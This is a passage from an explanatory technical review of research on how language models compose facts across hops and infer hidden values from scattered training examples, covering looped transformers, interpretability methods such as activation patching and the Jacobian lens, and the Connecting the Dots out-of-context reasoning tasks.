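| GPT-style, artificial symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, artificial symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
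| GPT-style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Zhang and colleagues took their real facts from an unusually dense part of Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about real entities. They started with the 100 best-connected people and gave the models 7.2 composed examples for each exposed fact, compared with a cited estimate of about 0.5 for a standard collection of multi-hop questions. The results show that looping can work with real facts in ordinary language, but not that real text provides enough composed examples.

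Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by repeating a four-layer block. With one pass, the model never learned to combine two unexposed facts. With two passes it learned to do so in about 7,000 epochs, and with four in about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, never succeeded. The looped model first memorized its training examples, then learned to answer unseen questions about exposed facts, and only much later learned to combine unexposed ones.

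In the ordinary model, Kohli and colleagues could read the bridge entity for unexposed facts only from about the seventh layer onward, which left few layers for a second lookup. Late retrieval could therefore contribute to the failure, but it probably doesn't fully explain it, because Zhang and colleagues' standard model could use unexposed facts in the first position.

### More loops and longer chains

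A looped model can also run for more passes than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations to test whether this would let it follow longer chains. They started with two-hop questions and added another hop whenever the model reached 95% accuracy on unseen questions of the current length.

In an early version of Kohli and colleagues' experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops appeared to succeed at 80. But when the researchers replaced internal vectors to see which ones affected the answer, only the last few relations mattered much. The models could often guess the final entity from these relations without following the whole chain. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that no relation linked two entities to the same one, and the last few relations were no longer enough to guess the answer.

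On the new data, a model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more passes, it could follow chains of up to 24 hops, but without them it struggled beyond its training range. A model trained with six passes learned up to 13 hops and reached 17 with extra passes. Extra passes did not help models trained with four or fewer follow longer chains. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers learned fewer hops than looped models of the same effective depth, and none could follow chains longer than those it was trained on.

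Kohli and colleagues trained their looped model on 15,000 questions for each chain length. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with ordinary transformers, each extra hop required about ten times as many questions unless the model learned shorter chains first. The two experiments used different graphs and training schedules, so looping may not account for all of the difference. But Kohli and colleagues' model did seem to learn a reusable step. In one run, it needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then very few more to reach 19.

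Too many passes made the models worse, an effect known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the model's score for the correct entity and its score for the strongest wrong one. This gap widened over the first passes and then narrowed. It was also smaller for longer chains, so extra passes could more easily turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Varying the number of passes during training slowed this decline. Kohli and colleagues also had the model stop once its answer was stable and confident, since a stable answer could still be uncertain. But the benefits of extra passes depended on the model's initial weights. With ordinary random weights, five training runs of the same five-pass model gave very different results, and one gained nothing from extra passes. The main experiments used a special initialization that made training more stable.

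### What happens when a looped model learns a new fact

A person who understands how to combine facts can usually do it with a fact they have just learned. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether the same is true of transformers that share weights across layers. They trained models until the models could combine unexposed facts, then taught them 2,000 new facts about familiar entities, along with 8,000 old facts and composed questions about the old ones.

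The looped models could use a new fact as the first step almost as soon as they had learned it. When the new fact was the second step, they found the correct bridge entity but failed to reach the answer. They succeeded only after another long period of training or with many more examples that used the new facts in composed questions. Looped models show the same asymmetry as standard transformers, even though they can return to the layers that hold the fact.

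The model may at first retrieve a new fact only from the entity's name, and need further training before it can also retrieve the fact from its internal representation of the bridge entity. This would also explain why looped models learn to combine unexposed facts so long after memorizing them. He and colleagues argue that the long training period gradually extends an existing way of answering to more facts, rather than teaching the model a new way to reason.

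A further experiment supports this. The researchers added composed examples that paired each relevant unexposed fact with an exposed one, in both positions. The model then learned to combine two unexposed facts in about 300,000 steps instead of a million, and handled new facts as well as the model that trained longer.

When the added examples used unexposed facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late in training, as it does in grokking. But the researchers couldn't read the bridge entity from the middle layers, and these models failed to combine new facts with old ones. Johnston and colleagues' probes showed that failure to read the bridge entity is weak evidence that it is absent. The failure with new facts is stronger evidence that high accuracy on unseen combinations doesn't always reflect a general method.

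### How general the failure is

Changing either the architecture or the training can restore composition, so the failure comes from the combination of the two and isn't a limit on neural networks in general. Looped models still need a lot of training to combine facts reliably, and the ones that He and colleagues tested couldn't immediately use new facts in the second position.

Nobody has yet shown in a controlled experiment that these remedies work in large language models. Kohli and colleagues warn against assuming that they do, since their own models were small and used a separate token for every entity and relation. They point to larger looped models, such as Huginn (3.5 billion parameters) and Ouro, which often beat bigger standard models on common benchmarks. But those benchmarks don't isolate the ability to combine unexposed facts. One study of Huginn's internal states found little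 evidence of latent reasoning, while another found that the states followed different patterns for correct and incorrect answers.

Looping may also make models remember fewer facts, which would offset some of the benefit of combining them more easily. In an experiment that Kohli and colleagues also cite, looped models trained on 250 billion tokens of text were better at reasoning than their scores on predicting text would suggest, but worse at memorization than standard models of the same effective depth.

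GPT-6 Astra succeeds with long chains, as we would expect if looping helps at scale. But Astra differs from earlier models in many ways besides its architecture, and outsiders don't know which of its facts appeared in composed examples. A better test would train a looped and a standard language model on the same text, with some facts appearing only in isolation, and compare how well the two models combine those facts. The test should also include facts added by later fine-tuning, since looping alone may not make those usable as second steps.

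## Evidence from inside large models

Outsiders who have a large model's weights can examine its internal vectors while it answers a question, even though they can't predict from its training data which questions it will get right. Suppose a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Changing the model's internal representation of Texas to that of another state should change the answer only if the model used Texas to reach it.

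### Reading a vector and replacing it

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,560 numbers for every token in the prompt. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) used the logit lens to read these vectors as words for the Dallas question and others like it. At the last position in the prompt, the name of the state typically became readable around layer 25, and the capital only after that.

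Zahedi and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces vectors to test whether the answer depends on them. They ran the question once about Dallas and once about Oakland, then copied the vector for "Oakland" over the vector for "Dallas" at the same layer and let the remaining layers run. This changed the answer only at layer 24 or below, while copying the vector at the last position changed it only from layer 25 upward. So the information the answer depends on moves from the city's name to the end of the prompt at around that depth.

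An attribution graph maps many influences at once for a single prompt. Each vector mixes many concepts, so researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. Researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so they check it by changing features in the real model. For Gemma 2 2B, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used about 2.5 million features and held attention fixed during the calculation, so its graphs don't show why the model attends to one word and not another.

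If a lens can decode "Texas" from a vector, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it. Wang and colleagues' small transformer, for example, did not use such information before it learned to compose. Proving that the answer depends on the information requires an intervention, such as patching.

### Measuring each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their data set, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 prompts of 52 types and came before SOCRATES, which several of them also built. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

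To measure the first hop, they took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to find the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which they call the entity recall score. Then they changed the phrase so it no longer referred to him, by naming another song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). A prompt counts as evidence for the first hop if the original phrase gives the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

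To measure the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model treat the prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let p₁ and p₂ be the model's next-token probabilities after the one-hop and two-hop prompts. Their similarity is

S = −½H(p₁, p₂) − ½H(p₂, p₁)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is low when both distributions favour the same tokens. Yang and colleagues moved the vector x slightly in the direction that most increases the recall score R,

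x → x + α∇R(x)

and checked whether S began to rise as α increased from zero. Chance is again 50%. The model doesn't have to know who Stevie Wonder's mother is, because the test only compares its two completions with each other.

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at whichever layer gave the highest share.

| Llama 2 model | First hop, compared with another song | First hop, compared with another relation | Second hop |
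|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The column headings use the "Superstition" example, but the figures cover all 52 types. Overall, the evidence is stronger for the first hop than for the second, and only the first-hop evidence grows with model size. In the two smaller models, however, the first hop's advantage depends on the comparison. Replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller" removes the original title, so an ordinary association between that title and Stevie Wonder could produce the higher score. When the title stays and only the relation changes, the smaller models do no better on the first hop than on the second. In the 7B model, the 71% comes from the last layer, so no later layer could use the bridge entity.

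The second-hop test is also more demanding than the first-hop test. The first-hop test only requires a name to become easier to read, while the second-hop test requires a tiny change to one vector to push the output in the right direction. The second-hop test would miss a model that used the bridge entity at another layer or position, so Yang and colleagues say their figures may be lower bounds.

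In the 7B model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests when the entity was changed, and up to 38% when the relation was changed, compared with 25% by chance. Two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the overall figure of 46% doesn't show that the two hops tend to occur together.

Results vary widely by type of question. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that up to 23% of types show strong evidence of latent multi-hop reasoning, with the route occurring in more than 80% of cases. However, the threshold for counting a type was a joint success rate of 64%, which is 80% squared. The 23% is 12 of the 52 types, the highest of six counts, one for each combination of model and way of changing the prompt. The lowest count was three types. Questions about the national anthem of an indirectly described country met the threshold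 in all six. This fits SOCRATES, where models were best at combining facts linked by a country.

### Sending a later vector back

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a more flexible way to read vectors, on six Llama and Pythia models. They took a vector from a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and substituted it for the placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then continued the list by describing whatever the vector represented.

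The bridge entity was readable at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. For questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts, the range was 41% to 78%. So a model often identifies the bridge entity (John Lennon) but still fails to produce the answer (Yoko Ono), and whether the bridge entity is readable poorly predicts whether the model will answer correctly.

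The layer at which the model finds the bridge entity may matter more. In Llama 3 8B's correct answers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the first detected movement of information from that position to the last one came at layer 10.2. In its wrong answers, the information moved at layer 7.5, apparently too early, since the bridge entity didn't appear until layer 11.9.

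Two of the six models don't fit this account, because the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in their failures than in their successes. One of the tests for movement was also looser for wrong answers. When the researchers blocked attention between the two positions, any change in a wrong answer counted as a sign of movement, but a right answer had to become wrong. Patchscopes may also make the bridge entity seem to appear too early, because the copied vector passes through more layers in the new prompt. Those layers could turn a representation of "the performer of Imagine" into one of Lennon, even if the model had not yet done so in the original prompt.

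Biran and colleagues tested the timing explanation with a method they call back-patching:

1. They ran a question that the model had failed and recorded the vector at one position in a later layer.
2. They ran the same question again and put that vector into an earlier layer at the same position.
3. They let the model continue from there and checked its answer.

The model can then process the vector again with earlier layers, much as a looped transformer does on its second pass. When applied at the end of the first hop, this repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model. When applied at the last position, it repaired 36% to 62%.

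These shares come from a lenient test, which counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and the 70B model, with 80 layers, has 3,160. Some repairs could be luck, and the main results include no comparison with an equal number of random changes. Using the method to answer new questions would also require knowing in advance which layers to choose.

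Luck would not easily explain which layers worked, however. In Llama 2 13B, most repairs at the last position came from moving a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones. This lets the model retry the second lookup using facts that may be stored only in the lower layers. At the position where the first hop ends, most repairs used a vector from a low layer, which probably gave the model more layers in which to identify Lennon. A late second lookup therefore seems to be only one cause of failure.

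### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Back-patching moves a whole vector, so it can't show which concept in the vector made the difference. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed a single concept inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their attribution graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered Sacramento.

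The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. A model can therefore compose an answer and recall it directly at the same time, with both routes raising the probability of the same word. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much the direct link normally contributes.

Features like the Texas ones also appear in other questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. An automated procedure found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of them. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, even on questions the model had originally got wrong.

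*ADAG* (2026) separates the hops in another way in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group of features labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer the Dallas question with "Texas", at 93% probability. The model had apparently completed the first hop but not the second.

Researchers can also swap concepts without building a graph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a vector affects the words that the model produces then or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences between how each layer and the last layer represent words. The logit lens assumes there are no such differences, so it works poorly in early layers.

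In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven", though neither number was in the sentence. The intermediate result appears before the final one, but this isn't a two-hop factual question because the model computes nine instead of recalling it as a fact about an entity.

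Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to repeat the Texas swap in Gemma 3 4B. If h is the vector at "Dallas", and t and c are the lens's directions for Texas and California, each of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − (h · t)t + 4|h · t|c

This edit removes the Texas component and adds a California component four times as large. Such edits at the city's name produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US questions. The same edit with countries worked in 98% of pairs, and random edits never did.

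Texas was also readable at the last position, from about layer 23. But swapping the state there produced the new capital in at most 8% of the US pairs, and on the Dallas question it made the model answer "California". The lens readings at the two positions look much the same, and only the edits show that the model depends on Texas at one of them. But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the last position might also hold Texas in a form that the edit doesn't change.

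The direction of the edit also matters. When Zahedi and colleagues edited at the city's name using the logit lens's directions for the same words, the swap succeeded in only 38% of US pairs and 25% of country pairs. The second-hop test on TwoHopFact also used the logit lens to choose the direction of its small changes, so its weak results may be partly due to the logit lens, although the models were different.

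### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model makes one hop after the other, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. With the Jacobian lens, Zahedi and colleagues found this order at the last position in 92% of the US questions. In the country questions, the capital became readable as early as the country, or earlier, 77% of the time. This pattern would be expected if the model had memorized a direct link from each city to the capital. Yet swapping the country in these questions changed the answer in 98% of pairs. The order in which entities become readable is therefore unreliable evidence about whether the answer depends on the bridge.

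In longer chains, the answer often appears surprisingly early. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They recorded the earliest layer where they could read the first bridge entity at the end of the head entity's name, and the earliest layer where they could read the answer at the last position. The table shows the results for Llama.

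| Hops | First bridge entity, average layer | Answer, average layer | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues define layer-order inversion as an entity later in the reasoning chain appearing at an earlier layer than one before it. They report none for two-hop questions. This is true on average, but the answer appeared before the bridge entity in more than a third of individual questions. The percentages cover only questions where both entities were readable at some layer, which was less than half of the two-hop and four-hop questions answered correctly. In GPT-J, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity on average for every number of hops.

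Readings from such early layers are also noisy. A vector from the fourth layer may contain little about the question, and Patchscopes may then produce a common country that happens to be the answer. To reduce this noise, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of readings least similar to the question, either across the whole data set or for each question separately. The inversion at four hops remained, but the average gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filter and 0.8 with the other. A better check would be to count how often a wrong answer of the same kind appears. Zahedi and colleagues did this for states and found that wrong ones rarely appeared.

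Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by treating the model's answer as a combination of several routes:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

One route goes hop by hop, and another recalls the answer directly from the whole question. On this account, the early layers make many related entities, including the answer, more likely, and attention in the upper layers then selects among them. A two-hop circuit would be the most probable route for some questions, but the model would not always follow it.

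They also tested whether the early signal affects the final answer. They ran each question with random noise added to the head entity, then ran it normally but replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from the noisy run. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the end of the question did more damage than replacing those at the head entity, especially in longer chains, but in Llama it did much less damage. So the early signal seems to have little influence in Llama, where the inversion is clearest.

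### Composed and direct answers

Khandelwal and Pavlick also found two kinds of processing when they applied the logit lens to two-hop questions. Sometimes the bridge entity became readable on the way to the answer, and sometimes the model reached the answer with no detectable sign of the bridge. This direct processing was more common when a linear function could convert the model's representation of the head entity into its representation of the answer. A model might learn such a function for two relations that often go together, and then treat them as one.

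But a bridge entity may be present even when the logit lens doesn't detect it. At the city's name in Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues could typically read the state from layer 7 onward with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 onward with the logit lens. The swap at that position stopped working shortly after layer 22. A researcher who relied on the logit lens could therefore mistake a composed answer for a direct one.

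None of these methods directly measures how often a model uses the bridge entity in ordinary questions. Readings can overstate its use because they include bridge entities that don't affect the answer. Swaps can also overstate it, because adding four times the normal amount of California may overpower a direct link from Dallas to Austin that would otherwise have decided the answer. Removing the bridge entity can understate its use, because the direct link may produce the right answer by itself even if the model normally uses the bridge entity too.

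The choice of questions adds to the uncertainty. Zahedi and colleagues tested swaps only on the 55 of 97 questions that Gemma answered correctly, all of which asked for capitals. In most of its errors, Gemma gave the bridge entity or repeated the city, for example answering "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa. TwoHopFact covers far more kinds of question, but its two tests record only whether a score rises or falls, so a prompt can pass both even if the bridge entity barely affects the answer.

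Researchers could get a better estimate from a broad sample of questions, including some whose bridge entities are years or people. They could remove the bridge entity and the direct link separately, then together, and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls each time. Removing them without substituting anything would avoid an unnaturally strong edit, and removing both would show when one route had compensated for the loss of the other.

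## Inferring a hidden value from scattered examples

In inductive out-of-context reasoning, the training text gives a model only indirect evidence of a fact, such as the distances from City 50337 to other cities, which identify it as Paris. When a model chains two facts, by contrast, the training text states both in full.

The distance from Sydney alone leaves a circle of possible places. The distance from a second city, such as Santiago, gives another circle, and the two usually cross at two points. If the distances were exact, a third distance could determine which point is correct.

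The researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometres in either direction to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. London and Paris are only about 340 kilometres apart, so their distances to any other city differ by at most that much, and often by much less. For example, both are about 17,000 kilometres from Sydney and about 11,650 from Santiago. To tell London from Paris, a model needs many statements about cities in different directions, so that the errors average out.

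Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would pool the statements. If z is the hidden value and d₁ to dₙ are documents that depend on it independently, then

P(z | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(z) × P(d₁ | z) × … × P(dₙ | z)

P(z) is the prior, or how plausible each value was before any documents arrived. Each distance may favour Paris over London only slightly, but the product of several hundred such factors favours it overwhelmingly. A neural network doesn't calculate this product, so we need experiments to find out whether it reaches the same conclusion.

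### Five tasks and a baseline

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues define each experiment by a hidden value z and two random procedures. One procedure, φ_T, generates the training documents D from z, and the other, φ_E, generates the test questions Q:

D ~ φ_T(z),  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The questions differ in form from the documents, none of which appear in the prompt. Some questions, called reflection questions, ask for z directly. Others ask for something that follows from z, such as a common food in City 50337.

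The researchers built five tasks of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all of them and GPT-4 on all but Functions, which would have cost too much.

| Task | Hidden value | What one training example gives |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city behind a code such as City 50337 | Its distance or direction from another city |
| Functions | The rule behind a random six-letter name | The output for one input |
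| Coins | A coin's probability of landing heads | The result of one flip |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two functions produce the data | Three inputs and outputs of one function |
| Parity Learning | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even |

A model might name Paris correctly just because Paris is famous. Testing the model before fine-tuning is a weak control, because it often refuses to answer questions about a code it has never seen and so scores artificially low. For most questions, the researchers therefore used a stricter baseline. They kept the correct answer fixed, shuffled the prompts, and measured how often the model gave that answer when asked about other codes. A model that always answers "Paris" scores 100% on the question about Paris, but its baseline is also 100%, so it gets no credit. With 19 functions, a model that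 always gives one of the 19 definitions but can't match definitions to names will score 1 in 19 on both measures.

### Cities

In the Locations task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random codes. They compared each hidden city with 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't locate it from a nearby city. They asked for both distance and compass direction, in five wordings each, which gave 5,000 examples per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities added another 45 for each, for a total of 25,225. They fine-tuned 10 copies of GPT-3.5 on this data, each with different codes.

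Excluding refusals, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When they had to choose a common food from five options, where the wrong ones came from neighbouring countries, they put 57% probability on the right one, compared with 20% for random guessing. Like the questions about Nadia and Scala, the food question combines a new first fact with an old second one, but here the model had to infer the first fact.

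Two features made the task easier. Every prompt began by telling the model that it worked for a GPS company and that each code stood for a real city, so it only had to work out which one. The researchers also chose well-known cities, because when the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey, as if its prior for Istanbul outweighed the evidence. They report that the model could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The 56% would probably have been much lower for a random selection of towns.

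### Functions

For the Functions task, the researchers wrote 96,000 prompts that looked like short Python programs. About half gave the output of one of 19 functions for an input between −99 and 98, with roughly 13 examples for each pairing of function and input. The rest combined functions, but used only 8 of the 19.

GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, though not reliably. It succeeded about 65% of the time for x − 1 but almost never for x + 5, where it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which have the right form but the wrong constant. It did worse on functions that multiply and then add. In a separate run with much larger constants, the model could define functions such as x + 883, so familiarity with the functions doesn't explain its successes.

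The model could also find an input that would produce a given output, although inputs always came before outputs in its training examples. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. The researchers suggest that the model could use its existing knowledge of how to invert simple functions. That knowledge would not help it reverse an arbitrary link between two names.

Combining two inferred functions was much harder. The model beat the baseline by 6% when it had to feed the output of one function into another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two outputs. The conditions were favourable, because this was the only test in the paper for which the training data included questions of the same type, though about the other eight functions, and the researchers kept the inputs between −15 and 14. The two figures have different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

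A model may compute a function well and still be unable to define it. In the discussion under Treutlein and colleagues' post about their paper, one of them compared how well each model predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range with how well it defined the same functions. The correlation was only about 0.16. One model computed 1.75x correctly for 82% of these inputs, but when asked to define the function, it gave 1.5x, 2x and 3.5x, among other answers.

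### Coins

The Coins task requires the most pooling, and the researchers calculated how much. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and both are equally likely. After 10 flips, the best rule is to guess 80% if there are at least eight heads and 70% otherwise. This rule is wrong about 35% of the time, because the expected counts, seven and eight, differ by only one head, and chance often moves the count by more than that.

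More flips help because the difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the random spread grows only with its square root. After 122 flips, the expected counts are 85.4 and 97.6, with standard deviations of about 5.1 and 4.4. A threshold of about 92 heads falls roughly 1.3 standard deviations from each, so the guess is wrong about one time in ten. Formally, the researchers looked for the smallest number of flips at which

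½P(H ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½P(H < τ | 0.8) < 0.1

where H is the number of heads and τ is the best threshold. The answer is 122, and an error rate of 5% takes 200. Since each training document reports a single flip, a model that gets this right nine times out of ten must have drawn on at least 122 documents. The figure assumes random flips, whereas the researchers fixed the proportions in their data directly, so it is better as a guide to scale than as an exact requirement.

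Each model trained on 1,500 examples per coin and went through them four times. When asked whether a biased coin's probability was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but the models that had trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on just from the probabilities it gave the two answers, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The evidence had clearly affected the models, even though half of them gave the wrong answer.

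The models may have erred because they had learned an exaggerated bias. When predicting flips of the 0.8 coin, they gave the more likely side a probability above 0.9. Rescoring the answers against these exaggerated values gave inconclusive results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better when asked just which side a coin favored, or how to bet on it. Only GPT-4 could tell a biased coin from a fair one.

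### Values without names, and logic

City 50337 and the coins have names, so a model might store what it infers under those names. The Mixture of Functions task removes this possibility. The researchers picked two functions from a set of five, such as x − 1 and 3x. Each training document showed three inputs and their outputs for one of the two functions, without naming it. The instructions did not reveal that there was a set of functions to choose from.

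After training, the model had to select the two functions in use from a list of all five (ten possible pairs). GPT-3.5 did poorly but better than the baseline. It was also better than chance at identifying how many functions were in use. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that a model can infer a hidden value that has no name, though they think the model still tied what it learned to the format of their prompts.

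Parity Learning requires combining several training examples to find the value of each variable, which is either 0 or 1. A single example might show that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, which leaves four possible combinations of values, with each variable as likely to be 0 as 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values 80% probability on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in other code, for instance to work out which of two words a program would print.

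However, the task doesn't strictly require pooling. The researchers drew the variables with replacement, so one variable can appear twice in a sum and cancel out. In A + A + B + B + C, the first four terms always add up to an even number, so the answer reveals C. If sums of four, five and six terms were equally common, about 6% of the examples would reveal a variable this way. A model that used these cancellations could learn the values one at a time.

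### When the inference happens

A fine-tuned model could infer that the hidden city is Paris in two ways. It could learn the city's identity gradually during training, or it could memorize the distances and combine them in a single forward pass when someone asks.

The researchers think the first is more likely because GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, given the examples in its prompt, did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. They gave it up to 200 relevant examples and asked the same questions, without letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, though it beat the baseline on the two function tasks. A model that can't combine examples in its prompt probably can't recall hundreds of them from its weights and combine them in one pass.

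This argument is persuasive but not conclusive. The fine-tuned models were trained on up to 32,000 relevant examples, although increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. Models may also handle the two sources of information differently. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), removing one direction from a model's internal state made it worse at comparing populations from memory, but not when it reasoned in writing first. Disabling the attention heads that read the prompt damaged reasoning over facts in the prompt but had little effect on answers from memory. So a model's failure with examples in the prompt may not reveal much about what it can do with information stored in its weights.

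Ordinary training could explain how the pooling happens. Each example changes the weights slightly so that the model predicts that example better. Changes that help with only one example tend to cancel out, while those that help with many accumulate. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves the prediction of every distance, so changes in that direction should accumulate. Evans likewise suggests that in some inductive cases, part of the reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

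This account would also explain why models can identify City 50337 but could not combine Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace. If training has already linked the code to Paris, the model only has to use that link and what it already knew about Paris. Training stored the facts about Russ and Hay separately, so the model had to make the whole connection when it answered.

### A single added vector

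A reader of Treutlein and colleagues' post proposed a more specific version of this account. GPT-4 can already produce text about the function x − 176 when it appears in a prompt, so it must have some internal representation of that function. Fine-tuning then only has to connect a new name to that representation.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They repeated the Locations and Functions tasks using LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to a layer's output. They then measured the correction for 20 tokens of a training prompt and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The corrections almost all lay along the same line. Instead of responding differently to each token, the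 layer was doing something close to

h′ = h + v

where h is its usual output and v is a constant vector. The researchers also trained v directly, without LoRA, and added it only at the tokens of the city's code or the function's name. This worked about as well as the fine-tuning or better. With the vector in place, the model could answer questions about the hidden city and describe the function.

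On this explanation, the vector makes the later layers treat "City 50337" much as they would treat "Paris", so the model can use everything it has learned about Paris without separately inferring the country or the food.

Some findings fit less well with the idea that the vector simply replaces the code with the city. If it did, it should resemble the difference between the model's internal states for the two names. Adding that difference in early layers does work, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it, and from one another when the researchers repeated training with new random seeds. Many different vectors can apparently have the same effect, and it is unclear whether they all activate the model's usual representation of the concept.

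The fine-tuning method also mattered a great deal. When Wang, Engels and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer, as is common, Gemma showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. It succeeded only when they trained a single layer, and the best layer depended on the task. They suspect that training fewer weights prevents overfitting. Testing only the all-layer version would have suggested that Gemma can't do induction.

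They did not test Coins, Parity Learning or Mixture of Functions. Mixture of Functions would be the most informative of the three because it has no name at which to add the vector. Outsiders also can't inspect GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the original results may have a different mechanism.

### Valid inferences and false ones

The same tendency to generalize can also produce unfounded conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models on facts about invented people. If several of these people live in Paris and speak French, a model that then learns Raul lives in Paris will tend to conclude that he speaks French. But it will also tend to conclude that a new resident of a certain country codes in Java if several other residents do. Neither rule is stated in the training data, so the model has to infer both from examples.

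Each experiment had five facts, each paired with one implication. The training data included both the fact and its implication for a fifth of the people, as few as four people per pair, and only the fact for everyone else. Huang and colleagues then scored the models much as Feng and colleagues had, by counting how many of the ten facts and implications the model ranked ahead of the correct implication, so 0 is a perfect score.

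| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

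Guessing among all ten candidates would give an average score of 4.5. A model that had learned only the answer's category, for example that it is a colour and not a profession, would average 2 by guessing among the five colours. Scores close to 2 are therefore weak evidence that a model learned the pairing. By this standard, all five models learned the real languages and connected sports with music, but the results for wrong languages are mixed, and Qwen shows no sign of having learned them. A model's existing knowledge seems to make an invented rule easier or harder to learn.

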